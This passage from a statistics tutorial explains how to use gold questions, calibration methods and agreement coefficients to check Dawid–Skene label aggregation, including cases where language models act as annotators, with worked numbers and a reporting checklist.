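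The standard error of a method's accuracy on randomly drawn gold questions follows the same formula as that of a voter's reliability measured with an answer key. With 100 gold questions and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%. Halving the standard error takes 400 questions. A perfect score on 100 questions is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

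Detecting a complete flip takes far fewer gold questions. A fit that is 80% accurate has a 98% chance of getting most of nine gold questions right, while its flipped version would almost always get most of them wrong.

The gold questions should be a random sample of all the questions, including those on which all the voters agreed. A sample of only disputed questions would miss every unanimous mistake, such as those made by Kohli's nine language models. If some types of question are rare but important, each type needs its own random sample. The people who supply the gold answers should not see the votes.

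Gold answers should also be very accurate. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* concludes that assuming imperfect tests are independent, even when they aren't, is much better than treating one of them as a gold standard. Two experts who settle their disagreements are a safer source of gold answers than one expert.

Comparing two methods takes fewer labels if we label only questions on which they disagree. Suppose Dawid–Skene and majority vote give different answers to 600 of 10,000 two-answer questions. A random 100 of the 10,000 would include about six of these, and the estimated difference in accuracy would have a standard error of 2.4 points. If we instead label a random 100 of the 600 and find Dawid–Skene right on 65, its estimated overall advantage is 0.06 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 1.8 points, with a standard error of 0.6 points. We can't use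 this sample to estimate either method's overall accuracy.

Gold questions can also improve the fit. Every answer update gives the gold answer a probability of 1 and that question's other answers 0, and calculates probabilities for the remaining questions as usual. The reliability update then uses all the questions. A voter who got 16 of 20 gold questions right and earned 60 credits on 80 others has a reliability of 76/100 = 0.76.

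Fixing the answers to gold questions also separates a solution from its mirror, which would otherwise fit the votes equally well. For a voter of reliability 0.8, each correct vote on a gold question is four times as probable under the right solution as under the mirror, and each wrong vote is a quarter as probable. Eight correct votes and two wrong ones therefore favor the right solution by 4⁶, or about 4,000 to 1. Gold questions used in the fit can't also be used to test the result, so some must be left out of it.

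### Two classifiers and 400 human labels

The June 2026 paper *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* relies heavily on gold labels. Two language models classified 35,278 code comments that mention AI tools. For task type, they chose among six categories and a false-positive label, and they disagreed on 11,781 comments. Human annotators labelled 500 comments. The researchers used 400 to set the starting category shares and confusion matrices, and kept 100 for testing.

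Two classifiers choosing among seven labels give 48 free vote frequencies, but the model has 90 unknowns, so many pairs of confusion matrices fit the votes equally well. When the classifiers disagree, we can't tell from the votes alone which one to believe. The human gold labels help because we can see how each classifier votes when the true category is known. EM then starts near matrices that match the gold labels, and tends to move little in directions that don't affect how well the matrices fit the votes.

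The priors favor correct votes, assigning 2.0 to the correct label and 0.5 to each wrong one. Used as pseudo-counts, these values add five imaginary votes to each row. They prevent zeros for rare categories and discourage solutions that swap category names, but they provide no evidence about which classifier is better.

On the 100 test comments, the combined labels matched the human labels with an AC1 of 0.70 for the type of task and 0.81 for the type of AI contribution. AC1 measures agreement, corrected for an estimate of chance agreement. Before the two human annotators settled their differences, their AC1 with each other was 0.76 for the type of task and 0.66 for the type of AI contribution, so the combined labels did about as well as a second person. With 100 comments, the standard errors are roughly 0.04 to 0.05. The evaluation doesn't include scores for either classifier alone, so it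 can't show whether combining them helped.

A larger gap is that the gold labels apparently contain no false positives, because the annotators removed 173 of them while building the human-labelled set. The method labelled 7,697 comments as false positives, more than a fifth of the total, and neither the starting values nor the test can show how many of those labels were right. A random sample that kept the false positives would have allowed a check. Fixing the 400 answers in every round would also have been better than using them only for starting values, because they are the only data that can determine what the two classifiers' votes cannot.

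### Calibration

Answer probabilities are calibrated if about 90% of the chosen answers with a probability of 0.9 are right. Dawid–Skene probabilities are usually too extreme because the method double-counts linked voters and overrates their reliability.

In the three-voter example, the fit chooses the same answers as majority vote, and only its probabilities are wrong:

| Votes | Share of questions | Fitted probability | Answers that are right |
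|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 47% | 99% | 88% |
| Linked pair outvotes Voter 3 | 31% | 97% | 57% |
| Pair splits, Voter 3 decides | 22% | 61% | 70% |
| All questions | 100% | 90% | 74% |

This can be measured on real data by sorting the gold questions into groups by fitted probability and comparing each group's average probability with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average absolute gap, weighted by group size, and is 0.19 here. The Brier score doesn't require groups. For two answers, it is the average squared difference between the fitted probability of 1 and the true answer. With 100 gold questions, three or four groups are enough, because the accuracy of a group of ten questions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points even when accuracy is 90%.

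Rozza and colleagues found severe overconfidence in their nine language models. The chosen answers had an average probability of 0.991, but only 76.9% were right, and the calibration error was 0.223. This was partly because their method counted eight sampled answers from one model as eight separate pieces of evidence. Counting them as one lowered the average probability to 0.917 and the calibration error to 0.155, while accuracy barely changed, at 76.7%.

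*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) suggests two corrections, both fitted on held-out labels. One is temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by the same constant T. In the example, the best T is about 3.2, which changes the three probabilities to 79%, 75% and 53%. The average probability is now close to the true accuracy, but the second group's probability is still far too high and the third's is too low.

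Isotonic regression instead fits any curve that never falls, and would give 88% to the first group and 62% to the other two. It needs more gold questions than temperature scaling. Neither method can put the second group below the third, because neither can reverse the order of the fitted probabilities. Correcting the order requires a better error model.

### Agreement coefficients

Many annotation projects skip these checks and report an agreement coefficient instead. If A is the observed agreement rate and C is the rate expected by chance, the coefficient is (A−C)/(1−C). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate.

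Accurate voters can have a low coefficient. Suppose 95% of questions have the answer 1, and two independent voters are each right 90% of the time, whatever the true answer. They agree on 82% of questions. Each votes 1 on 86% of them, so chance agreement is 0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76, and the coefficient is only 0.25. Voters who make the same mistakes also agree, so a high coefficient doesn't imply correct answers.

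In 2014, Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, compared such coefficients with a fitted Dawid–Skene model. The task was to choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, for 45 words with about 1,000 sentences each. Trained students had labelled most sentences once, and two to four of them had labelled 100 sentences per word to measure agreement. Passonneau and Carpenter then collected up to 25 crowdsourced labels per sentence and fitted the model to those. They give details for four words:

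| Word | Agreement coefficient of trained students | Model's answers with a probability of at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| add | 0.55 | 94% |
| date | 0.47 | 97% |
| help | 0.26 | 81% |
| ask | 0.20 | 83% |

Twenty of the 45 words had a coefficient below 0.50, yet for nearly all of them the model assigned a high probability to one sense in most sentences. The model also revealed annotators' habits, which a coefficient can't measure. When one annotator chose sense 1 of "help", for example, the most probable answer was often sense 6. The crowdsourced labels cost $0.33 per sentence, compared with $0.70 for the trained students.

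The study makes a strong case that agreement coefficients are a poor measure of whether individual answers are correct, but its evidence that the model's answers were correct is weaker. The coefficients and probabilities come from different voters, and a model that assumes voters err independently will produce high probabilities from 25 votes even when voters share mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter had no gold answers to check calibration against. For 23 of the words, the trained students' labels matched the model's on a relatively low share of sentences, and some of the dictionary's distinctions were doubtful. In 19% of the sentences with "meet", the students chose one sense and most of the crowd chose another, which a later edition of the dictionary removed.

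### What to report

Camuffo and colleagues provide a checklist for studies that use language models as voters. It includes agreement reported with bootstrap intervals, calibration scores and rules for when to call in human reviewers. They also ask for majority-vote results alongside Dawid–Skene results, and suggest a validation sample of 5–10% when the labels feed into a regression. For measuring accuracy, the number of gold questions matters more than the percentage. At 90% accuracy, a 5% sample of 1,000 questions gives a standard error of 4.2 points, while a 5% sample of 35,000 gives 0.7 points.

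A report on a Dawid–Skene analysis should state:

1. The number of voters and questions, the votes per voter and per question, and how the voters overlap.
2. The error model, the prior, and the assumption that excludes the mirror or names the classes.
3. The starting points, the stopping rule, and any other solutions with a similar likelihood.
4. Each voter's reliability with an interval. To get one, resample the questions with replacement, refit the model, and repeat a few hundred times.
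5. The accuracy of majority vote and of the best single voter on the same gold questions, and how often the methods disagree.
6. How many gold questions there were, who answered them, how the analyst drew them, and which ones stayed out of the fit.
7. The largest agreement residuals, the score on hidden votes, and calibration before and after any correction.

Refitting in step 4 also matters for comparisons. In the study by Rozza and colleagues, label-free weights had a small lead over label-based weights, but it was statistically significant only when they held their fits fixed. No resampling accounts for a wrong model, though, and *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that intervals often missed the true values when the tests were linked.

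Some results call for a simpler method or more data:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Majority vote does clearly better on gold questions | Use majority vote |
| The voters' reliability intervals all overlap heavily | Use majority vote, or collect more votes from each voter |
| One voter or a small group decides almost every question, and no gold questions support this | Use majority vote until gold questions can test the group |
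| Solutions with similar likelihoods give different answers | Add gold questions, or use majority vote on the disputed ones |
| Many answers remain near 50% after calibration | Collect more votes on those questions |
| Voters are often unanimous and wrong | Collect votes from a different kind of voter, or have experts answer |
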